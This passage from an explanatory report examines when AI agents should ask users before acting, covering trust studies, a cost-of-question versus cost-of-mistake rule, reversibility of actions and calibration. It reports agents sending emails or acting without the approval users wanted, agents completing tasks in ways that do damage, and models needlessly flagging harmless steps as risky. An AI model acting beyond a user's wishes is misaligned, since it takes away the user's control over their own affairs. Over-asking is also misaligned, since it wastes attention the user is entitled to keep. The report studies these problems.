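To study how trust changes, Oh and colleagues had the same 30 people read logs of a simulated week and rate their trust on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was always correct, and the logs differed only in whether it followed the user's wishes about asking. It could violate them by going ahead when the user wanted approval or by asking when the user had told it to go ahead. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes then ignored them, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the opposite change raised it by 1.27. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered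 only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action highly appropriate (4.71).

Needless questions also damaged trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice", when the user had told it not to ask. But people tolerated needless questions more readily than unasked actions. Participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about asking, and one that respected those wishes but left out a few details. The second agent received 68.3% of choices when the user wanted to approve actions first, but only 15.0% when the user had delegated the action entirely. An unwanted action may therefore change a person's limits more than an unwanted question does.

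That last step is a guess, because the reported results concern trust and don't show whether people wanted more questions afterwards. Someone who distrusts an agent might use it less or check its work later, and still not want to answer its questions. The participants also spent less than an hour reading about a week of somebody else's calendar or shopping.

The student study gives some reason to doubt that one bad experience makes people more cautious about everything. All 20 students did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. Their wish for the agent to ask averaged 2.85 on the task before the email and between 2.40 and 2.55 on the three tasks after it. Pochampally and colleagues regard the fixed order as a weakness because it keeps them from separating the effect of a task from the effect of its position. The later scores at least show that the students' alarm about the email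 did not spread to comparing internships or planning a schedule. They may well have been more cautious about another email, but the study included only one.

If a user has changed their mind, the log should show when. For weeks, the user accepts emails that the agent sends without asking. Then one goes wrong, and the user objects to later emails of the same kind. If complaints about asking and about acting without asking alternate from the beginning, or the user became more cautious before the incident, something else is responsible. The developer should also check that the product's default permissions didn't change at the same time.

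### The person judges by results

An agent may send ten emails without showing them to the user first and get a complaint about only the one that caused trouble. Psychologists call it *outcome bias* when people judge a decision by how it turned out, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. The classic experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Twenty students rated pairs of such decisions that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. Elsewhere in the paper, people were more willing to let someone decide for them after a good outcome, which is close to the judgment a user makes about an agent.

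The original samples were small, but later studies found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the operation succeeded, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. These cases are hypothetical, but in an experiment in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), participants judged other people who acted for them. Luck influenced their judgments even though they could see exactly how much effort the other person had made.

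The evidence about software is less consistent. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found that users who got better results rated the same AI agent as more capable, more benevolent and higher in integrity, although the users' own behaviour had caused the difference in results. But Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. Blame is different from complaint, though, since a user who doesn't hold software morally responsible for a lost order may still tell it to ask next time.

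People care about more than results. The students objected to the unseen email although most of them thought it was adequate or good, and Oh and colleagues' participants lost trust in an agent whose work was always correct. But both studies asked people for their opinion, and the students had to name the most confusing or risky part of every task. In ordinary use, nobody asks users what they think, and a user whose email was well received has little reason to raise an objection. A good result may stop people from complaining without making them any happier that the agent didn't ask.

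A developer who treats silence as consent can overestimate how often users are happy for an agent to act without asking. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails without showing them to the user, who would have wanted to see 20 of them first. Two of those 20 go wrong and the user complains, but the other 18 go well and the user says nothing. A developer who counts every email that drew no complaint will conclude that the user was happy not to see 98 of them, when the correct number is 80.

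The timing of a complaint helps to show whether a user is judging the agent by results. A user who objects as soon as they notice the email, or who writes "that's fine, but ask me next time" after a good result, is not. Judging by results is more likely if the user objects only after the supplier's angry reply and didn't comment on similar emails that went well. Even then, the user may be reasoning sensibly. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Users rarely know what an agent checked before it acted.

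### The person misreports what they want

Users may also be wrong about what they want when they describe it to agents in general terms. Lai and colleagues showed 50 people who regularly handle email at work 15 pairs of hypothetical emails each, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. Effort predicted people's choices (a correlation of 0.597 across the 16 emails) and urgency did not. Yet when participants later ranked the four factors, urgency came first on average. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing and in 66% of their reflections afterwards.

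Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people considered the two almost equally important. Predictions that weighted the factors by people's rankings were right 57.7% of the time, only slightly worse than the 58.9% achieved by weighting the factors equally without asking anyone. Weights based on people's choices reached 61.3%, so none of the methods predicted well. The study also measured behaviour by having people choose between descriptions, and nobody received a draft.

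The study is about wanting help rather than wanting to be asked, so it shows only that people can be wrong about their reasons in a similar case. A more ordinary problem is that people can state a rule more broadly than they mean it. Someone who types "stop asking me about emails" is probably thinking of the meeting reminder on the screen, not of every email the agent might send. The student who told OpenClaw to send the email and then wished it had stopped may have done something similar.

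A developer should suspect misreporting when a user's reactions repeatedly contradict the user's own rule. For instance, a user may insist that the agent send routine replies without asking, yet rewrite most of the drafts they see. If the rewritten drafts all involve money or important clients, the user has stated the rule too broadly, and the higher stakes explain the rewrites. Developers should consider misreporting last, because it could explain almost any contradiction.

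### Telling the explanations apart

Nearly all of these explanations fit the user who was asked about a file name and then found that the agent had accepted a two-week delay by email. The email had more at stake, went to someone outside the company, and turned out badly. The two complaints can't show which explanation is right, but other events in the same log might. For each explanation, the table shows how the user should react to three emails to the supplier if that explanation alone were true. The agent sent all three without showing them to the user, and none caused trouble. The table assumes that a bad experience would make the user cautious about every later email.

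| Email sent unseen | Stakes matter | Outside contacts matter | The bad experience changed the user | Only results matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line acknowledgement, after the quarrel | Accepts | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| A new delivery date, after the quarrel | Objects | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| A new delivery date, before the quarrel | Objects | Objects | Accepts | Accepts |

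Each column is different, so a log with several emails of each kind could in principle separate the four explanations, but in practice they combine. A user who cares about stakes but speaks up only when something goes wrong will say nothing in all three rows, and so will one who cares only about results. To tell these two apart, the developer has to ask the user about an email that went well, or show them the next one before it goes out and see whether they change it.

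## Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

An agent that acts on its best reading of a request is wrong with probability q, and acting on a wrong reading costs the user L, so acting costs q × L on average. Asking costs c, the time, attention and delay that the question imposes, whatever the user answers. If the answer always settles the matter, asking leaves no risk of a mistake, and the agent should ask when

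q × L > c

L and c need the same unit, and minutes of the user's time are convenient. If a mistake would cost money or cause embarrassment, a builder can estimate how many minutes the user would give up to avoid it.

### A working day in minutes

Suppose an agent has to rename 20 files and send two client emails in a day, and each question it asks takes the user one minute to answer. For each file, the agent has a 20% chance of picking a name the user doesn't want, which takes two minutes to correct. For each email, it has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but a mistake takes an hour of apologies and phone calls to fix.

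The expected loss is 0.4 minutes for each rename and three minutes for each email, so the agent should rename the files and ask about the emails. The table compares this rule with three others, in expected minutes per day.

| Policy | Renames | Emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Always act | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Ask when q × L exceeds c | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ask when q exceeds 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 26 |

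Asking whenever the agent is unsure works worse here than asking about everything. The agent asks twenty needless questions and sends two emails without asking, so by evening the user has grounds for both complaints. Moving the cutoff doesn't fix this. With a cutoff below 5% the agent asks about everything, with one of 20% or more it asks about nothing, and anywhere in between it asks only the needless questions. No single cutoff suits both renames and emails, because the break-even chance of error, c/L, is 50% for a rename and less than 2% for an email.

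The user may still complain about an agent that follows the rule. It will get four file names wrong on an average day. The answers to 19 out of 20 questions about emails will only confirm what the agent was going to do, so those questions will look unnecessary, even though each prevents an expected loss three times as large as the burden of answering it. A developer who penalised every question whose answer changed nothing would teach the agent to stop asking about emails.

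Asking often doesn't prevent every mistake, especially when the agent is requesting confirmation. If the user notices a mistake in the draft only a fraction r of the time, the question prevents a loss of r × q × L instead of q × L. For these emails, asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than a third of the mistakes. A user who approves drafts without reading them loses a minute on each request for no benefit.

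The rule also treats every decision separately. If all twenty renames depend on the same naming convention, one question about it could prevent the whole expected loss of eight minutes, even though no single rename justifies asking.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

LookOut, the calendar add-on that Horvitz built, could also do nothing, because it offered help that nobody had requested. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. Four utilities cover acting and not acting, each with a user who wants the service and one who doesn't. Two more cover asking. Horvitz's paper leaves the values open, so these are only for illustration:

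| What LookOut does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment, given the text of the message. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by p and 1 − p:

- Acting: p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.0 = p
- Asking: p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.2p
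- Doing nothing: p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.7p

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when p is one third, and acting and asking are equally good when p is 0.875. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and 0.875, and act when p is above 0.875.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the probability needed for acting, while a rushed user loses more from inaction, which lowers it. If the utility of a needless question falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because the user is concentrating, asking is best only when the probability that the user wants the action is between 50% and 80%. The agent should then do nothing in some cases where it would otherwise have asked, and act without asking in others.

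The basic rule is the upper of Horvitz's two thresholds, which separates asking from acting. Let q be the probability that the agent has misread a request. Let a correct action have a value of 0, a wrong one −L, and a question −c whatever the answer. Acting is better than asking when q × L is less than c. The lower threshold, which separates doing nothing from asking, matters mainly for unrequested help, because a user who has delegated a task rarely wants the agent to leave it undone.

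LookOut estimated p with a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar after each message. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut also tried to offer help at the right time. Horvitz timed how long several people looked at a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer messages, up to a limit. In its speech mode, it also gave users more time to answer if they said "hmmm". Horvitz's paper doesn't test whether people got more done with LookOut's thresholds than with a button they could press when they wanted help.

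### What a question costs

The example's one minute per question is only an assumption. Answering may take five seconds, but the user first has to notice the question and remember the task, and afterwards has to get back into their own work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two older experiments on interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the harm depends on when in a task the interruption comes. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in a paper subtitled *More speed and stress*, measured the burden of recovering. If interrupted people hurry to make up lost time, a builder who measures c only by the time taken will miss part of it.

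Anthropic's study of its own staff offers some of the best recent evidence on how agents compete for attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that a week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers and researchers can't be reading most of it.

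The study also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

These figures show that attention is scarce at Anthropic but don't give a value for c. The 80% is a share of agents' time, which may be cheap, and an agent can be waiting for its next instruction rather than an answer. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic also sells these agents and has built its work around them, so few other offices will work this way yet.

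An engineer in the study complained that the agents were like children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a cut finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the user has to open each one to see whether it matters, so trivial requests take almost as much attention as serious ones. An agent could lower c by stating what is at stake, so that the user can leave questions about file names until later. Some employees have instead built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

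A builder may not need to know c precisely. In the working-day example, the rule leads to the same decisions for any c between 0.4 and 3 minutes. If c is above 3 minutes, perhaps because the user is about to give a presentation, the rule would have the agent send both emails without the user seeing them. If the emails can wait, it would be better to hold them for an hour, which would bring c back down. The rule leaves out this option because it compares asking now only with acting now.

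### Looking for the answer first

An agent often has better options than asking or guessing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues model agents that can also search for the missing information or work on other parts of the task. The paper's running example is a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

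Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let m be the initial probability that they do, and s the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

m × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − m + m × (1 − s)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that k searches missed it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they missed it. With m = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. With each failed search, the chance for the next one falls, to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and then 2%.

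How long the agent should keep searching depends on what a successful search would save. In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, the agent has nothing else to do. Each period of delay costs 1, each answer costs the person 1, each search costs 0.1, and the person is available in half of the periods. Once the agent has asked, a successful search spares the person from answering and avoids an average wait of two periods, which saves 3 in total. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent stops after five failures.

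Until the agent asks, a successful search also saves the cost of notifying the person. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If the cost is 3, it should ask after one failed search; if 8, after three; and if 60, after six. Wang and colleagues call this number of failures the asking threshold. The term can also refer to an expected loss, and both thresholds rise when interrupting the person costs more.

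Having other useful work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because it can do that work while waiting for an answer but not while searching for one. Suppose that notifying the person costs 1, that a single search settles whether the records contain the answer, and that there is an even chance that they do. If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first has a lower average cost than asking first (3.1 compared with 3.3). If it also has one period's worth of other work, such as calculating what each supplier would charge including delivery, asking first has a slightly lower average cost (3.55 compared with 3.60).

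This improvement requires more of the person, who now answers in 75% of cases instead of 50%, while the total cost falls by only 0.05. If the cost of each answer were above 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would again have the lower total cost. Wang and colleagues also found that extra work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined with repeated searches. A builder who underestimates the value of the user's time will conclude too readily that the agent should ask early.

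Asking first works partly because the agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the person replies. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, it would have more reason to search first. An interface that lets agents withdraw questions can therefore lead them to ask more questions while still reducing the total burden of questions and mistakes.

### Several agents and one person

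When one person oversees several agents, each question also delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues show that questions therefore can't be ranked by looking at one task at a time. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't in the records, and only the person can resolve task C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. Once C joins them, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer by searching in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C.

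An agent therefore can't work out the priority of its own question, however well it understands its own task. Setting priorities requires seeing all the waiting questions together. Finding the best order exactly takes too long with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs. For each pair of tasks, they calculate how much more the two lose when they share a person than when each has a person of its own. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents that can do nothing without an answer lose 4 and 1 per period. The agent losing 1 goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the total loss.

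Wang and colleagues tested this method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It cost 18.2% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% less than searching once and then asking, and 30.6% less than asking in random order.

Most of those savings come without coordination. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that chooses sensibly between searching, working and asking for each task but ignores how that choice delays the other tasks. Their method saved only 1.1% compared with that policy. For someone with three or four agents, nearly all the benefit comes from each agent making a sensible choice by itself. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12.1% on average.

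A smaller experiment used real language models, with a scripted person answering their questions. Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol each had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. When searching was expensive and the person was available in a quarter of the periods, coordination saved 11.2% on average, but the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks (standard deviation 27.2 percentage points). When searching was expensive but the person was always available, coordination saved nothing. The agents recognised every document that settled the question and rejected every one that didn't, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent trusts an outdated record.

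The method also needs reasonable estimates of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that figure 20 percentage points too low, the policy that ignored the other tasks did slightly better.

The model's biggest omission is that its agents never act on a guess. They always find the answer or get it from the person, so they can't take unilateral action, and L plays no part in the model. An agent can therefore use q × L to decide how much time to spend resolving an uncertainty, and the model to decide how to resolve it. If guessing a file name has an expected loss of 0.4 minutes, a one-minute question isn't worthwhile, but a quick look at how the user named the other files in the folder may be.

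### Early and late questions

The loss from a mistake, L, grows as the agent works. If the agent has misunderstood what a report is for, every page it writes adds to what the user will have to throw away, so a question is worth most at the start. But waiting can help, because the agent may find the answer as it works, which lowers q.

Gulati and colleagues measured how much an answer helps when it arrives late. They took 84 tasks from three benchmarks and removed one piece of information from each, such as the goal or the source of the data. The agent could not ask for it, but a simulated user supplied it at a fixed point between 10% and 90% of the way through the task, based on the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. They tested four models with repeated attempts, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

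The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in tasks of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair in tasks of up to 121 actions.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
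| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. In tasks this short, the 10% point falls at the first or second action, so in practice the agent has to settle the goal before acting. Information about inputs was less valuable at first and lost value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring.

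Gulati and colleagues overstate these results in their abstract, where they describe any clarification in the second half of a task as worse than none. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents still did clearly better with information that arrived at the 90% point than without it. The steep early loss for goals appears only in MCP-Atlas, where it is based on 18 combinations of task and model. In the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents failed most of the office tasks even with full instructions, so timing made little difference. The safest conclusion is that earlier answers are usually better and that late ones can still help.

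Agents also waste more work when answers come late. In TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% point to 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

With an email, most of the possible loss comes from sending it, and a wrong draft does little harm before then. The agent can therefore write a draft first and ask the user about it before sending. If it did the same with a long report, it would ask only after doing all the work.

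Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, in 100 office tasks each, all with something missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Because every task had missing information, GPT-5.2 may be asking too rarely, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as over-asking. Its clearer fault is that it asked so late.

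## Estimating stakes, reversibility and the chance of error

To decide whether q × L exceeds c, an agent needs to estimate L, the harm a mistake would do to the user, and q, its chance of making one. It can work out much of L by looking at the files, accounts and people its action would affect. Estimating q is harder, because the agent has to judge how well it has understood the request.

### What a mistake would cost

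Six questions cover most of L: what the action changes, who will see the change, whether anyone can undo it, who can undo it, how long they have, and what undoing it requires. The table gives the answers for four common actions. The first two involve Git, a version-control system that saves a copy of each tracked file, but not of untracked files, whenever the user commits.

| | Delete a tracked file | Delete an untracked file | Send an email | Make a refundable purchase |
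|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The file leaves the folder, but Git keeps the last committed version | The only copy may be gone | A message reaches someone's inbox | Money leaves the account and the seller starts on the order |
| Who sees it? | Nobody, until the user shares the deletion | Nobody | The recipient, and anyone they forward it to | The seller |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, except for edits since the last commit | Only from a backup or the trash | Not once it has arrived | Mostly, by returning the item |
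| Who? | The agent | Whoever controls the backup | Nobody, though the user can send a correction | The seller, at the user's request |
| Until when? | As long as the history exists | Until the backup expires | A few seconds, if the mail program delays sending | The refund deadline |
| At what price? | Seconds, plus redoing any lost edits | Redoing the work | An apology, and whatever the recipient has already done | Postage, any fee and the time it takes |

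Several of these questions follow *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email breaks the third condition as soon as it arrives. Undoing a purchase needs the seller's cooperation, so a purchase is at best *compensable*, meaning that a further action puts the user in an acceptable position at a known price. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive.

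Knowing that someone can undo an action doesn't yet give a value for L, because undoing helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose that happens with probability d, that undoing the action costs U, and that a mistake nobody catches costs H. Then

L = d × U + (1 − d) × H

Suppose a wrong purchase would waste money worth 300 minutes of the user's time, a return takes 20 minutes, and the user notices the mistake before the return deadline nine times out of ten. L is then 18 + 30 = 48 minutes. An agent that treated a refundable purchase as a loss of only 20 minutes would underestimate L by more than half. The agent still needs to estimate H separately, from factors such as the amount of money, the number of recipients, and whether a message commits the user to anything.

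### The same command in different states

Suppose an agent deletes a report. If Git tracks the file and nobody has edited it since the last commit, one command restores it. If the user has spent the morning editing it without committing, the same command restores yesterday's version and the morning's edits are lost. If Git never tracked the file, Git has no copy to restore. The agent can find out which case applies by checking the file's status before deleting it, which takes less than a second.

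Waghmare and Sufi ran controlled tests of other actions and found the same pattern:

| Action, and how to undo it | When undoing works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file, then restore a saved copy | Nobody has edited the file since | A colleague has added a paragraph, which the restored copy erases |
| Commit in Git, then step back one commit | The agent's commit is the latest | A colleague has committed since, so the colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays |
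| Create a database table, then delete it | The table is still empty | Someone has added a row, which disappears as well |
| Close a browser tab, then reopen it | The unsaved text was in a plain text box, in Chromium or Firefox | The text was in a rich-text editor, or the browser was Safari |

Each result comes from a few constructed cases, so the tests show that undoing an action can fail but not how often. In the first three rows it fails because somebody has done more work in the meantime. An estimate of L can therefore go out of date between planning an action and taking it, so the agent should check the state again just before it acts.

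A fixed label for each tool can't capture any of this. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own five classes, which run from no effect to irreversible, and compared the results with the classes they had drafted for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, partly because the marks can't express "compensable". Neither set of labels can be assumed correct. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, leaving 75 unchanged and raising 67. Many of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

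### How accurately models judge consequences

Rules can't cover every action on the web, so agents often rely on a model to predict what an action will do. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions on 4,939 actions from 193 websites, which annotators labelled safe, low-risk (minor and reversible, such as adding an item to a cart) or high-risk (significant or irreversible, such as sending an email). The leading models of early 2025 labelled fewer than 60% of actions correctly and identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training on part of the data raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it identified from 20% to 76%. On kinds of website left out of the training data, it still missed a third of high-risk actions.

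The models also overestimated risk. They gave a high-risk rating to a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page and to an intermediate page of a passport application, although nothing happens until the applicant submits the form. An agent guided by such a model could interrupt the user at the checkout button and still send an email without showing it to them first.

Newer models should do better on these examples, but risks that depend on the state of the computer remained difficult in 2026. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) took computer tasks that an agent could already complete and kept the instructions the same, but altered the files or settings so that the easiest route would do damage, for instance by overwriting something unrelated. The agent completed 17 of 45 tasks unsafely. The best model they tried as a checker was 79.9% accurate on single actions, but having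 it review the agent's actions during these tasks reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15.

In a more predictable alternative, a person writes rules for how each action can be reversed, and software checks them against the current state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a score between 0 and 1. An action that can be reversed exactly scores near 1, a compensable action loses a fraction for costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8.

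Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service in three industries with six models, and average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but in retail the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the blocks may also have prevented harm that wasn't counted. Still, customers often want irreversible things done. A low reversibility score is a reason to raise L, but whether to ask also depends on q and c.

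Agents can also learn reversibility from experience. Reinforcement learning researchers have built classifiers that recognise when an agent has got into a state it can't leave, such as the one in *When to Ask for Help* (2022). An earlier method learned which of two states usually comes first, because a change that only ever happens in one direction is probably irreversible. According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), that method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss a longer way back. These methods need many attempts, which are safe for a simulated robot but not for an agent sending real emails it can't take back.

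### Not knowing what the user wants, and not knowing how to do it

An agent can be wrong because it misunderstood the request or because it carried out the right request badly. A question to the user helps mainly with misunderstandings, so the q in the rule for clarifying questions is only the part of the chance of error that an answer could remove. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of putting the wrong figure in a budget, and a wrong figure would take 30 minutes to sort out. The expected loss is three minutes, so a one-minute question would be worthwhile if it could prevent all of that loss. But if 9 of those 10 percentage points come from a formula the agent may have got wrong, and only 1 from doubt about which quarter the user meant, asking about the quarter prevents an expected loss of just 0.3 minutes. The agent should check the formula instead.

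Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to rate how incomplete a request is separately from how confident they are that their chosen action will help. The agent rates incompleteness before each action. A rating of 0 means that only one reading is possible, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 that critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

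Matsnev modified two sets of tasks for the tests, one about online shopping and one about household chores in a text-based simulation. Half of the requests had a detail removed, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on. The comparison below is with a method that differs only in having a single confidence score. Each figure is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests) with recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about).

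| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Separating the scores helped in nine of the ten comparisons. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 36% higher than with one score and 73% higher than with a simpler method that also discarded the agent's earlier scores.

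These gains start from a low base. An agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of about 0.67, since half of its questions would be justified and it would miss nothing. The two-score method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. When correct silence also counts, agents made the right choice in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is about chance. GPT-5.1 did especially badly at shopping. It asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were about complete ones.

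The extra instructions may also distract the agent from its task. On simulated versions of real websites, GPT-5.1 completed 32.1% of tasks with the simplest method and 19.2% with two scores. Matsnev found that in failed runs the agent often reasoned about whether the request was complete and thought little about the action. Averaged over all models and tasks, though, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

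The method also ignores stakes, because a rating of 0.5 makes the agent ask regardless of whether the doubt is about a file name or a payment. A builder would have to convert the rating into a probability of error before using it in the rule.

### What happens when q is wrong

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 5% of the cases where it reports a 5% chance of error go wrong. In the working day described earlier, the agent renamed 20 files and sent two emails. Each question took one minute, a wrong file name wasted two minutes, and a wrong email wasted an hour. The table shows what the agent does if its estimates of q are right, five times too low, or five times too high.

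| | Correct q | q five times too low | q five times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: estimated q | 5% | 1% | 25% |
| Email: estimated loss | 3 minutes, so ask | 0.6 minutes, so act | 15 minutes, so ask |
| Rename: estimated q | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| Rename: estimated loss | 0.4 minutes, so act | 0.08 minutes, so act | 2 minutes, so ask |
| Actual expected cost of the day | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |

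If the agent's estimate of q is five times too low, it sends both emails without showing them to the user and does no better than an agent that never asks, while an estimate five times too high makes it do no better than one that always asks. Smaller errors do no harm here, because the agent still asks about the emails unless it understates q by a factor of three or more, and still renames the files without asking unless it overstates q by a factor of 2.5 or more.

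Errors of this size occur in practice, mostly towards overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished a set of tasks estimated its chance of success at 77% but succeeded on only 22%, so it understated its chance of failure by a factor of more than three. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and the method.

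Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that confidence reported during a task didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps the agent had taken. They also point out that you can't infer much about the whole task from calibration at each step. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error, the task succeeds about 60% of the time when errors are independent and 95% of the time when they always occur together.

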